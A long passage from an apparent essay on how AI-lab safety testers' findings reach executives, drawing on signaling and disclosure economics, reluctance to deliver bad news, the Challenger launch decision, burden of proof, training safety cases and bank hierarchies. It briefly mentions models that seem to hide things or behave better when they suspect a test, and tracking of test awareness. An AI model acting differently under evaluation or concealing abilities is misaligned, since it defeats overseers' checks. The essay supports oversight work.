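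Both of them are worse off as a result. The executive's average squared error is about 0.031 with the two words, compared with 0.083 if he heard nothing, so he still benefits from the conversation. The tester's average loss, measured against the response she wants, is about 0.041. If he could see the severity for himself, her loss would be only 0.01, because his response would always be 0.1 weaker than she wants. She would therefore give up her freedom to exaggerate if she could prove what she had found.

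### Why true alarms get discounted

When the tester in this example finds a severity of 0.95, she says "serious". She would have used the same word at 0.35, so the executive responds as if it were 0.65. Given what he knows about her, he is right to discount the alarm, but the company still responds far too weakly to a near-catastrophe. Her reassurances are more informative, because a cautious person says "minor" only for a narrow range at the safe end of the scale.

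For a product manager who wants a response 0.1 weaker than the executive does, the dividing line moves to 0.7. His "minor" covers everything below 0.7, but his "serious" brings a response of 0.85. An executive should therefore take particular notice when the person keenest to launch is worried. The people whose job is to look for danger are more likely to have a reputation for caution, so with words alone they are least persuasive when the danger is serious.

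*Signaling Games* (2007), an overview of this research, describes two ways in which talk can fail completely. If someone wants the same thing whatever the truth is, they can't convey anything by talking. That would apply equally to a tester who opposes every release and a manager who supports every one. Communication can also fail between people who want exactly the same thing. If executives treat the safety memo as a formality, testers have no reason to write it with care, so the executives are right to ignore it, and neither side can fix this alone.

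The same overview describes ways to make cheap talk more informative. A sender may be credible when she ranks several things, even if she would not be credible about the size of each. A tester could say that a model's hacking ability worries her more than its knowledge of biology, and the executive could trust the ranking even if he discounts her account of each. He can also ask two people who know the same facts. If their biases are small enough, both may report honestly, because he can respond to a mismatch in a way that neither of them wants. This requires two separate reports, so it no longer works if a team lead merges them into one summary.

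### Why checkable results tend to come out

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie, because the recipient can verify whatever they disclose. Two papers from 1981 began this second approach, and both reached a surprisingly optimistic conclusion.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose boxes each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, and buyers can count them after the sale, so they would discover a false label. If he labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller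 gains nothing by being vague and might as well state the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can withhold any of them but can't misreport them. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is bad, so his best strategy is to disclose everything.

The same reasoning applies in a lab. Suppose a team that wants to launch has run a safety test scored from 0 to 100, where 100 is safest, and the executive knows that a score exists and can verify any score the team reports. A team with 100 will show it, so if the team shows nothing, the executive can infer that the score is 99 or less. A team with 99 will then show its score to avoid looking worse than it is, and the same reasoning continues down the scale until showing nothing implies a score of 0. The executive therefore learns the score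 even if the team has no particular wish to be honest. This reasoning doesn't apply to claims the executive can't check, such as "the safest model we have ever tested", which resembles Grossman's example of a statement too vague to verify, a doctor's claim that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world".

Tests of what a model can do are a harder case. *Signaling Games* gives the example of a pianist, who can prove that she plays at least as well as she just did but not that she can't play better, because she may have played badly on purpose. The same applies to capability tests and to searches for deception, where a success proves the ability but a failure proves only that the model failed that time, with that much elicitation. Checkable evidence is therefore more convincing to people further up the chain when it raises an alarm than when it reassures, while roughly the opposite is true of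 the cautious tester's words.

### When silence no longer means bad news

The 1981 result depends on the recipient knowing that there is something to disclose. Milgrom pointed out that his buyer can in effect verify even the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. In practice, companies often keep bad news from investors for some time. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offered two theories of why managers might withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't hurt the company's earnings. In the better-known one, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report.

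A team can hide bad results when an executive can't tell whether it ran a test. Suppose the executive thinks there is a 50% chance that a team has run a certain safety test. If a score exists, it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with 1 the safest, and a team that hasn't run the test can't prove that it hasn't. The team will then report any score above about 0.41 and withhold the rest. When the executive hears nothing, the team may have no score, in which case he expects its model to be average, or it may be hiding a bad one. Averaging over both possibilities gives him an estimate of about 0.41, so a team with a score of 0.2 makes its model look much safer by keeping quiet. Even if he is 90% sure that the team ran the test, it can still hide scores below about 0.24.

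Disclosure can also fail because it takes work. Preparing a result for a review body may take a tester several days, and once everyone knows this, silence may mean only that the result wasn't good enough to justify the work. On the same scale, if the executive's estimate has to rise by at least 0.1 to make the work worthwhile for the team, scores below 0.2 stay unreported. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) presents a model of companies and investors in which the manager likewise reveals only sufficiently good news.

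Readers also have limited time. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's results, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer allows for this by assuming that every omitted result is no better than the worst one he saw. A review body that receives three results from a team it knows to have ten should assume the same about the other seven. This will keep it from being too optimistic on average, but it still won't know whether those results were slightly worse or terrible.

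A sender who chooses what to investigate may report everything she finds. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, altered Crawford and Sobel's model so that the sender must spend resources to learn anything. She then passes on all she knows, because she wouldn't spend resources on information she meant to withhold. This offers a lab only limited reassurance, because a team could report every result it has, fully and honestly, after deciding not to run the one test that might have delayed the launch.

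### Five test set-ups and one reassuring result

Selective reporting (picking out the favourable result) is easy even with hard findings, as a second invented example shows. Suppose a model can write a working computer virus, and a team tests for this ability with five set-ups that differ in their prompts, supporting software and number of attempts. Each set-up has a 30% chance of missing the ability, independently of the others.

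All five set-ups miss the ability with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so a team that reports every result will almost never falsely reassure the executive. But the chance that at least one set-up misses it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so a reporter who is free to choose can usually show a result that is true, reproducible and reassuring. He may not even feel that he is choosing, because if four set-ups find the ability and one doesn't, he can persuade himself that the four were unrealistic.

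The executive's conclusion should depend on how the team chose which set-up to report, even though the memo might be word for word the same. Suppose he starts with a 50% estimate that the model has the ability, and the set-ups never detect an ability that isn't there. If the team named one set-up beforehand and it found nothing, he should lower his estimate to about 23%. If the team ran all five and then reported one that found nothing, he should lower it only to about 45%.

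Real set-ups are rarely independent. If all five rely on the same weak prompt, they may succeed or fail together, and in the extreme case all of them miss the ability 30% of the time. A complete report would then be much less reassuring than if the chance of all five missing it were 0.24%. Selection can also exaggerate danger, because a tester who wants to stop a launch can pick the most alarming result. If each set-up independently gives a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one of the five will do so for about 23% of harmless models.

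Two well-known remedies work best together. The team can settle its list of tests before it sees any results, and it can report every run, including those it abandoned. The list lets the executive know which results to expect, so he can notice when one is missing and again treat its absence as bad news. Reporting every run stops the team from repeating a listed test until it gets the score it wants. This needn't make the memo longer. "The ability appeared in four of five set-ups" takes one line, and the executive can ask about the fifth.

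Both remedies have drawbacks. Anthropic moved away from specifying its tests in advance because the best ones kept changing, and a red-teamer limited to planned tests will miss whatever she didn't think of. But a team can settle its list on the morning of the tests, which is early enough to stop it from selecting tests by their results, and can add unplanned tests afterwards if it labels them. The count of runs should come from a log that the reporter can't edit. Someone other than the launch team should choose the list. Otherwise the team can avoid an awkward test by never planning it, as Pei's sender would. Google DeepMind's use of evaluators from outside the development team helps, provided they choose the tests as well as run them.

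### Telling the boss what he already thinks

Reports can lean towards the manager's opinion even when the subordinate doesn't care what the company decides. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) describes a firm with no objective measure of a subordinate's work. Her manager can judge her report only by comparing it with what he has learned himself, and he rewards her if the two agree. If she has some idea of what he thinks, she will move her report towards it.

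Suppose a tester's own evidence points to a severity of 0.8, but she has gathered from meetings that her manager expects about 0.4, so she reports 0.6. He now has what looks like a second opinion close to his own and may become more confident, even though her figure is partly based on his opinion. The more her bonus or promotion depends on his view of her judgement, the more she gains by guessing what he thinks. The firm could make these rewards depend less on his view, but it would then be less able to reward hard work. A checkable result eases the problem because the manager can compare it with a second run of the test instead of with his own beliefs.

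Chung and Harbaugh found a related effect that doesn't depend on pay. In their model, experts recommend the action the decision-maker already favours, even when everyone knows the experts are unbiased, and the decision-maker discounts the advice accordingly. They report that most subjects in their experiments showed a limited dislike of lying. Disclosing what the experts stood to gain improved communication but didn't guarantee unbiased advice. An executive could at least ask testers for written conclusions before telling anyone what he hopes to hear.

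### How well the assumptions fit an AI lab

Testers and executives may have similar aims. Many people who test models for danger chose to work at their company, and some executives worry about the same dangers. Owning shares could align them further, since a tester who owns shares also loses money if a launch slips. Crawford and Sobel's model then predicts more informative reports, but it covers only how well the tester and the executive understand each other. If both own shares and want a weaker response than the public would, findings could reach the executive almost undistorted and still lead to a bad decision.

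In the worked example, the executive also knows exactly how cautious the tester is, whereas real executives have to guess. An executive who overestimates the tester's caution will discount her warnings too much, and might do the same with a whole safety team's warnings because one colleague objected to everything.

The cheap-talk model assumes no direct penalty for misleading a colleague, but in practice most people dislike doing it, and a transcript may come to light later. Testers and executives also deal with each other repeatedly, so a tester can build a record of being right. She might build it faster by writing down predictions that events will settle, such as that outsiders will defeat a certain safeguard within a month of release. Grossman's work on warranties suggests why this could help. A buyer can't easily judge a car's quality, but he can see whether it breaks down, so a guarantee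 against breakdowns can stand in for proof of quality. The tester's record would help less with catastrophes, which are too rare to show who judged them well. Repeated dealings can also make her more timid, because a surprising finding that turns out to be wrong will damage her credibility the next time.

The worked example assumes that the executive can choose any strength of response, but often he can only launch or hold. Suppose he would hold a model above a severity of 0.5 and the tester would hold it above 0.4, so they disagree only about findings between 0.4 and 0.5. If she simply recommends launching or holding, he does best to follow her every time, because the average severity is 0.7 when she says "hold", which is above his limit, and 0.2 when she says "launch", which is below it. A plain recommendation can therefore be more trustworthy than a graded account of how bad things are,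 though it gives him little help in deciding which safeguards to add.

The disclosure result depends most on the reader, who has to notice what is missing and assume the worst. A buyer of apples does this because he is spending his own money. An executive who hopes to launch next week may prefer to draw no conclusion from a missing test result, and if things go wrong he can truthfully say that nobody told him. Requiring the report to list every planned test, with either its result or the reason it has none, would make that excuse harder to use.

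## Silence, softened language and the demand for proof

A tester may keep bad news to herself even when she and the executive want the same thing and she gains nothing by staying silent. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages", and have studied it since 1970. It can lead people to leave a finding out of a report, or to report it late, without meaning to mislead anyone.

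### Reluctance to deliver bad news

In the first experiment, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser asked volunteers to tell a stranger called Glen, who had yet to arrive, to phone home for either good or bad news. Volunteers were more willing to tell him which kind of news it was when it was good. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the two psychologists designed the experiment to exclude other reasons for silence, such as expected punishment or the way the recipient had previously treated the messenger. Vaswani (2014), in a blog summary, reports that all but one of the volunteers passed the message on after Glen prompted them. If so, most of them were waiting to be asked, and an executive who asks testers what worried them may hear concerns that weren't in any memo.

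People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they will never meet the recipient. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. The cards carried good or bad news for the addressee, either important or trivial. Finders sent on more of the good news than the bad, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid. This suggests that people are more reluctant when the stakes are higher, which would be a problem for AI labs.

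Later researchers have confirmed the effect but disagree about its cause. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, calls it a robust finding. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), 330 women worked in pairs, and researchers timed one woman in each pair as she gave the other good or bad news. The women were reluctant to give bad news to friends as well as strangers, and a wish to make a good impression best explained the results. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, found signs of a private fear of upsetting the recipient. The reluctance was much the same face to face, by text message and by email, so moving a safety discussion from a meeting to a memo may do little by itself to reduce it.

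The volunteers in these experiments had a single message to deliver, usually about somebody else's life, whereas a safety tester is paid to find problems and her colleagues expect to hear about them. She is probably less reluctant than the volunteers were. But her finding has to pass through several people, and a small loss at each step adds up. If each of four people passes on a worrying detail 90% of the time, it reaches the top only about 66% of the time. The team lead who writes the summary may also be more reluctant than she is, since he has to face the executive.

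### Silence as a habit of organisations

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) looked for the causes of silence in the workplace rather than in the individual. They argued that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about possible problems on a large scale. Managers who fear negative feedback, or who think they know best, discourage staff from speaking up, though they may not forbid it. Staff compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is risky or useless, and newcomers learn this from colleagues before trying it themselves. On this account, a company could replace a timid tester with a bold one who also stops reporting problems within a few months.

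Their paper set out a theory, and the figures usually quoted with it come from other sources. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, the two researchers' own summary, cites a magazine survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed employees about what they didn't tell their bosses. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, the sample was 40 full-time employees from various industries, with an average of four years in their jobs, and 85% described being silent about a problem at work.

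That is 34 people. The researchers' summary gives the same percentage for interviews with working MBA students, so these are probably the same interviews counted twice in the literature. The figure shows only that most people have kept quiet at some time. It doesn't show what share of their concerns they kept back or whether those concerns were important, which an executive would need to know.

Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people who make software and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. Insecure jobs and company incentives often stopped them from getting a concern resolved, even when they had identified it clearly. Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied employees whose job was to bring AI ethics into products. These employees struggled to get attention in companies organised around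 launches, found ethics hard to express in the metrics their companies used to set goals, and took a personal risk when they raised an issue.

Both studies predate the current models, and neither is about people who test for catastrophic risks. For a 2026 feature mentioned by thezvi, *New York Magazine* interviewed people who had left AI companies over their concerns. This is closer to the subject, but people who resigned in protest are not a typical sample.

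### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had argued against the launch the night before. A Presidential Commission later questioned most of the people involved, so the record of how the engineers' concerns were passed on is far better than anything available for an AI lab.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed that work. Marshall's project managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore at headquarters was above him. Since 1982, NASA had classed the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After an O-ring eroded in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at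 Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it six times in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. Several inches of review papers for Challenger's last flight didn't mention the O-ring problem, although Mulloy testified that he had told everyone.

On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed because no shuttle had flown with its O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), and they raised the matter with Marshall by telephone. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager on the call, heard a recommendation to delay and suggested telling Aldrich, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard some questions that needed looking into. Reinartz decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level and passed on only the "general nature of the concerns" to the director of Marshall. The engineers'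 warning had become milder within one phone call, perhaps without anyone intending it.

The engineers made their case in a second call that evening. Roger Boisjoly had inspected the boosters from the coldest earlier flight and found a long arc of jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had escaped past the first one. He thought cold made the rubber too stiff to seal in time. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back. Someone else pointed out that a flight at 75°F (24°C) had also left soot. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left much more soot, and that it was darker.

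Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Mulloy rejected the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private, and the discussion lasted thirty. Thompson and Boisjoly argued their case again until they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA it now supported the launch.

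The managers had some evidence for their position. Soot after a warm flight counted against the idea that cold was to blame, and in Thiokol's tests an O-ring had still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. But Boisjoly and Lund both said the burden of proof had changed. Before earlier launches, Thiokol had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not prove absolutely that the motor wouldn't work.

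The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that this demand was impossible to meet. Only one of the six booster joints failed on the day, so a proof that the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong about the other five.

Thiokol had data that could have partly supported Boisjoly's worry. The discussion of temperature had centred on flights with damaged O-rings, and leaving uneventful results out of a report can hide a danger as well as exaggerate one. When the Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of about twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been less than 1 in 200. Anybody could have checked that comparison. It would not have shown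 what would happen at 26°F, far below the temperature of any earlier flight, but it would have answered the point about the warm flight with soot.

### When no one breaks a rule

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. Management's odds implied one loss in about 274 years of daily launches, but NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

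Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before Challenger's last, which may have made management's lower estimate of the risk seem based on experience. But if the chance of losing a shuttle were 1 in 100 per flight, a run of 24 safe flights would still happen about 79% of the time, so the record was little help in choosing between the two estimates. Management's figure looked precise but was no firmer than Boisjoly's worry, since nobody could have checked it by counting flights.

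The best-known explanation of how NASA came to accept the risk comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* uses her study to re-examine the call of 27 January. In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers analysed each new sign of damage, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and approved the next flight. Damage that would once have alarmed them became normal, and they judged the next, slightly worse case against it. She called this the normalisation of deviance. It affected the engineers too, because they had taken part in many of those analyses and helped to justify flying.

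Vaughan also argued that no one broke a rule. The managers held the required reviews, signed waivers they had authority to sign, and took the contractor's recommendation. NASA's engineering culture expected people to support technical arguments with numbers, and by that standard Boisjoly's impression of blackened grease was weak evidence. The commission had also found that NASA followed the launch review procedure for this flight, even though important concerns never reached the top. This is more worrying for an AI lab than misconduct would be, because stricter enforcement of the rules would not have helped.

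Hindsight weakens the lessons of the case. People know about Boisjoly because the shuttle was destroyed, and few have read about engineers who opposed a launch that went well. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that engineers object to one launch in ten and managers always overrule them. Suppose also that 5% of those launches fail, compared with 0.5% of the others. Inquiries would then find that slightly more than half of all failures followed an overruled objection, but a manager who had overruled many objections would accurately remember that about 95% of those launches went well. He would still be wrong to ignore objections, because the disputed launches were ten times as likely to fail as the others.

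Later accounts of Challenger partly share this problem, since most draw on the commission's evidence and many repeat its conclusion that communication failed. But the objection applies mainly to whether Boisjoly was right. The constraint, the waivers and the missing reports were all on record before the launch, and asking him for absolute proof would have been a mistake even if the shuttle had landed safely.

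### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines whether people must show that a model is unsafe to stop its release, or show that it is safe to allow it. This can matter more than the evidence. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 0.5% chance that a release will cause severe harm. A trusted tester then tells him that the model seemed to be hiding something, though she can't show it, and he raises his estimate to 5%. The same increase would stop the release if he requires the chance of severe harm to be below 1%, but not if he holds models back only when severe harm is more likely than not.

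The first rule excludes soft findings almost automatically, since an unsupported worry will rarely raise anyone's estimate above 50%. This can happen even when everyone is polite, takes notes and sincerely invites concerns. Staff who see it happen several times will conclude that speaking up is useless, as Morrison and Milliken's theory predicts. They may then never produce even the hard findings that they could have reached with another week's work.

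Which rule makes sense depends on how bad the harm would be compared with a delay. If severe harm would be 100 times as bad, the executive should hold the model whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 100. For a catastrophe the ratio could be far higher, and the people who want to launch should have to make the case. For a small fault that an update could fix next week, it is reasonable to launch unless someone can show a real problem. NASA's managers treated a part failure that could kill the crew as if it were this kind of small fault.

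Putting the burden of proof on those who want to launch has drawbacks too. Nobody can prove that a model is safe, any more than Lund could prove that the motor would fail, so a company that demanded certainty would never release anything. It has to decide how strong the argument must be, as well as who must make it. If an unproved worry can stop a launch, people can also use worries to win other disputes, and executives may respond by trusting testers less. Some testers might speak up less, because a remark that could cost the company billions is harder to make than one that will go into an appendix. The lost postcards support that fear a little.

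The same dispute has arisen over a draft federal bill that Wiblin says Anthropic has been circulating, and which he criticises in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. By his account, a government that wanted to halt the training of a model would have to prove in court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. He thinks it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within the next year would be enough. This is a critic's reading of a leaked text. Governments normally have to justify restricting a company, and a low bar would be open to political abuse. But under such a rule a regulator would have to prove the danger, as Boisjoly was asked to, with less access to the data than he had.

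### Safety cases before training

A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to operate the system. Thiokol's engineers remembered NASA's reviews working this way until the night before the Challenger launch. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and Google DeepMind already requires one before it releases a model at a critical capability level.

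OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, applies the idea to training, before release. OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

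The guidelines create some new ways for a tentative finding to be taken into account. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for gaps in the safety case and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team must respond. Because the dissenter has been told to bring bad news, they risk less by delivering it than a tester who volunteers it. They also only have to show that the argument for the model's safety has a gap, not that the model is dangerous. A tester who thinks that a model behaves better when it suspects a test could point the dissenter to such a gap, even without a transcript to prove it.

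She still has to tell him, and he has to think it worth including. The training team could also answer that there is no evidence for her suspicion, which would leave her to prove it. A better answer would be a test designed to settle the matter, or a safeguard that works even if she is right. OpenAI's guidelines partly address her particular worry. The Indian Express reports that they recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting levels at which this blocks further progress.

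Some specialists doubt that safety cases suit AI at all. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate. He argues that attempts to do this for a highly capable AI quickly run into unsolved scientific questions. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests why, because a safety case limited to the test environment would not have covered the company that was harmed. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, has a similar doubt, even though he wants labs to run more like nuclear plants. In an interview quoted by thezvi, he calls alignment a science problem and says "we don't know how" to solve it. If he is right, reviewers would have to either stop almost every frontier run or accept arguments with large gaps in them.

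Much therefore depends on the reviewers. According to the Chinese report, a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all review the safety case, and any one of them can stop the run. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such power over releases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the vetoes but would extend them to the board and technical staff, so that they aren't all held at one level of management. By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced.

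Thiokol had close to a veto in 1986, because Hardy had said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. To stop the launch, Lund needed only to repeat his recommendation. He gave way because he had come to believe that he needed proof that launching was unsafe. A head of safety who believes they need the same kind of proof will rarely stop a training run because a tester is uneasy.

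## Many layers or local authority: which structure carries which finding

An executive who can't check whether a tester's unease is justified could let her act on it, for example by giving her the power to delay a release. Whether this is wise depends on what the tester knows that the executive doesn't, what she wants, and who suffers if she is wrong. Economists have studied the same choice in banks, where head office can decide whether to approve a loan or leave the decision to the officer who has met the borrower.

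### Why soft knowledge goes ungathered

The previous sections assumed the tester already has a finding. In Stein's 2002 model of firms (*Journal of Finance*), a local manager has to work to learn anything, and he works less if he expects his knowledge to go unused.

The model company has two divisions, each with a manager and two projects. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. The company has four units of money to invest and can put zero, one or two into each project. A manager who makes an effort may find out which of his projects are good. But he wants as large a budget as possible, so if asked, he will claim that both are good. The chief executive therefore can't rely on what he tells her when his knowledge is soft.

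In Stein's sample figures, one unit earns a profit of 0.05 in a bad project and 0.10 in a good one, and two units in a good project earn 0.19. The other numbers here follow from these.

Suppose first that the divisions are independent and each manager always has two units. If he learns nothing, he puts one unit into each project and can expect a profit of 0.15. If he learns which projects are good, he can expect 0.17, because half the time he has one good project and one bad one and can put both units into the good one. His research is therefore worth 0.02.

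Now both managers report to a chief executive who can move money between them. From her own research, she learns only whether a division has two good projects. If exactly one division does, she gives it all four units. The manager of the other division may know that one of his projects is excellent, but he can't prove it and has no money left to invest in it. He faces this whenever his rival's division has two good projects, which is one time in four. If the chief executive's research always succeeds, the value of his own research falls from 0.02 to 0.015, so he puts less effort into it.

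The company may still gain from having a chief executive, because she moves money to where it earns more. If each independent manager has a 90% chance of learning about his projects, the two divisions together earn 0.336 on average. Under the chief executive they would earn about 0.345 if that chance stayed at 90%, but only about 0.330 if discouragement cut it to 40%. The two arrangements earn the same when it falls to about 62%, which is a large drop for a one-quarter cut in the reward. Stein claims only that the independent divisions can do better.

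### When managers can prove what they know

The result changes if a manager can show the chief executive what he has found. A manager who can prove that both his projects are good may now receive a third or fourth unit, so research can increase his budget as well as help him use it better. With Stein's figures, and if everything he learns is provable, his research is worth more than ten times as much to him as it would be in an independent division. The hierarchy therefore gets more research from both managers than independent divisions would, and it allocates money better because the chief executive has better information.

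Even so, a manager with two bad projects can keep quiet. As in Dye's theory of silent managers, the chief executive can't tell whether the manager is hiding something or has learned nothing.

Stein also considers managers who can choose which kind of information to look for. Because only provable information wins them money, they will pursue it even when it is a poor use of their time. With his figures, a manager would choose research he can document even if it succeeded less than a tenth as often as research he can't. The company ends up with many careful reports that contain little of use. A safety team that has to compete for staff and computing could similarly run another large batch of automated tests, which produce a good chart, when a week of open-ended conversations with the model would have taught it more.

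The argument applies to layers as well as to the size of a company. If a firm removes its middle managers, the people below them expect less interference and so have more reason to learn about their projects. The chief executive also has more reason to do her own research, which well-informed middle managers would have made redundant. Stein concludes that extra layers do more harm when information is soft, since hard information can pass through them intact.

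### Formal and real authority

Stein built on a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, which is the right to make a decision, and real authority, which is actual control over it. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. Stein's chief executive has formal authority over the budget, but if she does no research and her managers' knowledge is soft, she can do no better than give each of them two units, the same as they would get without her.

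A chief executive of an AI company who signs every release may be in the same position. If he can't judge the tests and always follows the recommendation he is given, whoever wrote the recommendation has made the decision, and that may not be the testers. A team lead who reduces twelve worries to one mild paragraph may have more real authority over the release than any of the testers.

Aghion and Tirole argued that subordinates show less initiative when a superior is likely to overrule them. One of their remedies was to give the superior so much other work that he has no time to interfere, which is in effect a promise not to. They also thought that a company could formally hand over some decisions for good. Stein describes a rival view, from George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, that the people at the top of a company can always take a decision back, so a promise to stay out of it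 depends on the boss's reputation. OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive designate someone else to decide on releases, but it doesn't stop him from taking the decision back the week before a launch.

### Letting the tester decide

In 2002, Wouter Dessein compared asking an informed subordinate for advice with letting her decide. He showed that a superior should delegate as long as his disagreement with her is small compared with his own uncertainty. Delegating means accepting her bias in full, but the decision then uses everything she knows.

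The earlier example of the cautious tester shows how this can benefit the executive. The severity of a finding lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and she wants a response 0.1 stronger than he does. When she can tell him only "minor" or "serious", his average squared error is about 0.031. If he lets her choose the response, it is always 0.1 too strong for him, so his squared error is 0.01.

In this example, delegating beats asking for advice whenever her advice is informative, which requires the gap between them to be below 0.25. Delegating also beats deciding without her until the gap reaches about 0.29. But if the executive already knew that the severity was between 0.4 and 0.6, he could choose 0.5 himself with an average squared error of about 0.003, and he should keep the decision. He should also keep it if he can check her finding, since he then gets her knowledge without her bias. The case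 for delegating is therefore strongest for soft findings about a new kind of model, where the executive knows least.

### What happened inside banks

Banks offer a good test of these theories because they record what their loan officers reported, who approved each loan and whether the borrower repaid it. Stein summarises a 2005 study of small-business lending that he wrote with Allen Berger and three others. Small banks relied more on personal contact with nearby borrowers and less on accounting records than large banks did, and they seemed better at getting credit to firms that had trouble finding it. Small banks owned by large holding companies behaved more like independent ones, which suggests that a big organisation can keep some of the benefits of local authority. Stein reports the direction of these differences but not their size, and the banks compared may differ in their customers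 as well as their structure.

Liberti and Mian (2009), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, studied the files of all 424 corporate borrowers at a large multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. Each file contained audited accounts and the loan officer's marks, from 1 to 7, for qualities such as the professionalism of the firm's managers. The bank had five levels of approval, and before the officer started detailed work on a firm, fixed rules determined which level would make the decision. Officers approved about 27% of the loans themselves.

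When someone higher up approved the loan, its size depended less on the officer's marks and more on the accounts. The pattern held when Liberti and Mian compared only loans prepared by the same officer, and when they controlled for the characteristics the bank used to assign firms to levels. The marks for the vaguest qualities lost the most weight.

The change came all at once between the second and third levels, and only where the approver worked in a different region from the officer. Marks from more experienced officers also lost less weight, perhaps because senior staff had learned how to read them. Familiarity between the two people seems to matter at least as much as the number of levels between them. An AI company might preserve more soft findings by having a decision-maker sit near the testers for a month than by removing a level of management.

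The study is a limited guide to what information hierarchies lose. The officers had already reduced their impressions to marks on a form, so it can't measure what they never wrote down. It doesn't establish whether officers made less effort, shaded their marks or failed to convey what they meant. It also doesn't show that senior approvers were wrong to trust the marks less.

Skrastins and Vig (2019), in *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, come closer to showing that the decisions themselves got worse. They studied a state-owned Indian bank with roughly 2,000 branches from 1999 to 2006. The bank added a layer of management to a branch when its loans and deposits had stayed above a set amount for two years, and removed one when they had stayed below it. About 500 branches gained or lost a layer, and the researchers compared each one, before and after the change, with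 unchanged branches in the same district and quarter.

Each new layer added a more senior manager who could approve larger loans. To isolate the effect of the layer, the researchers looked at loans of under 500,000 rupees (about $11,000), which the most junior managers could approve both before and after the change. The only difference for these loans was that a more senior person in the branch could now overrule the junior manager.

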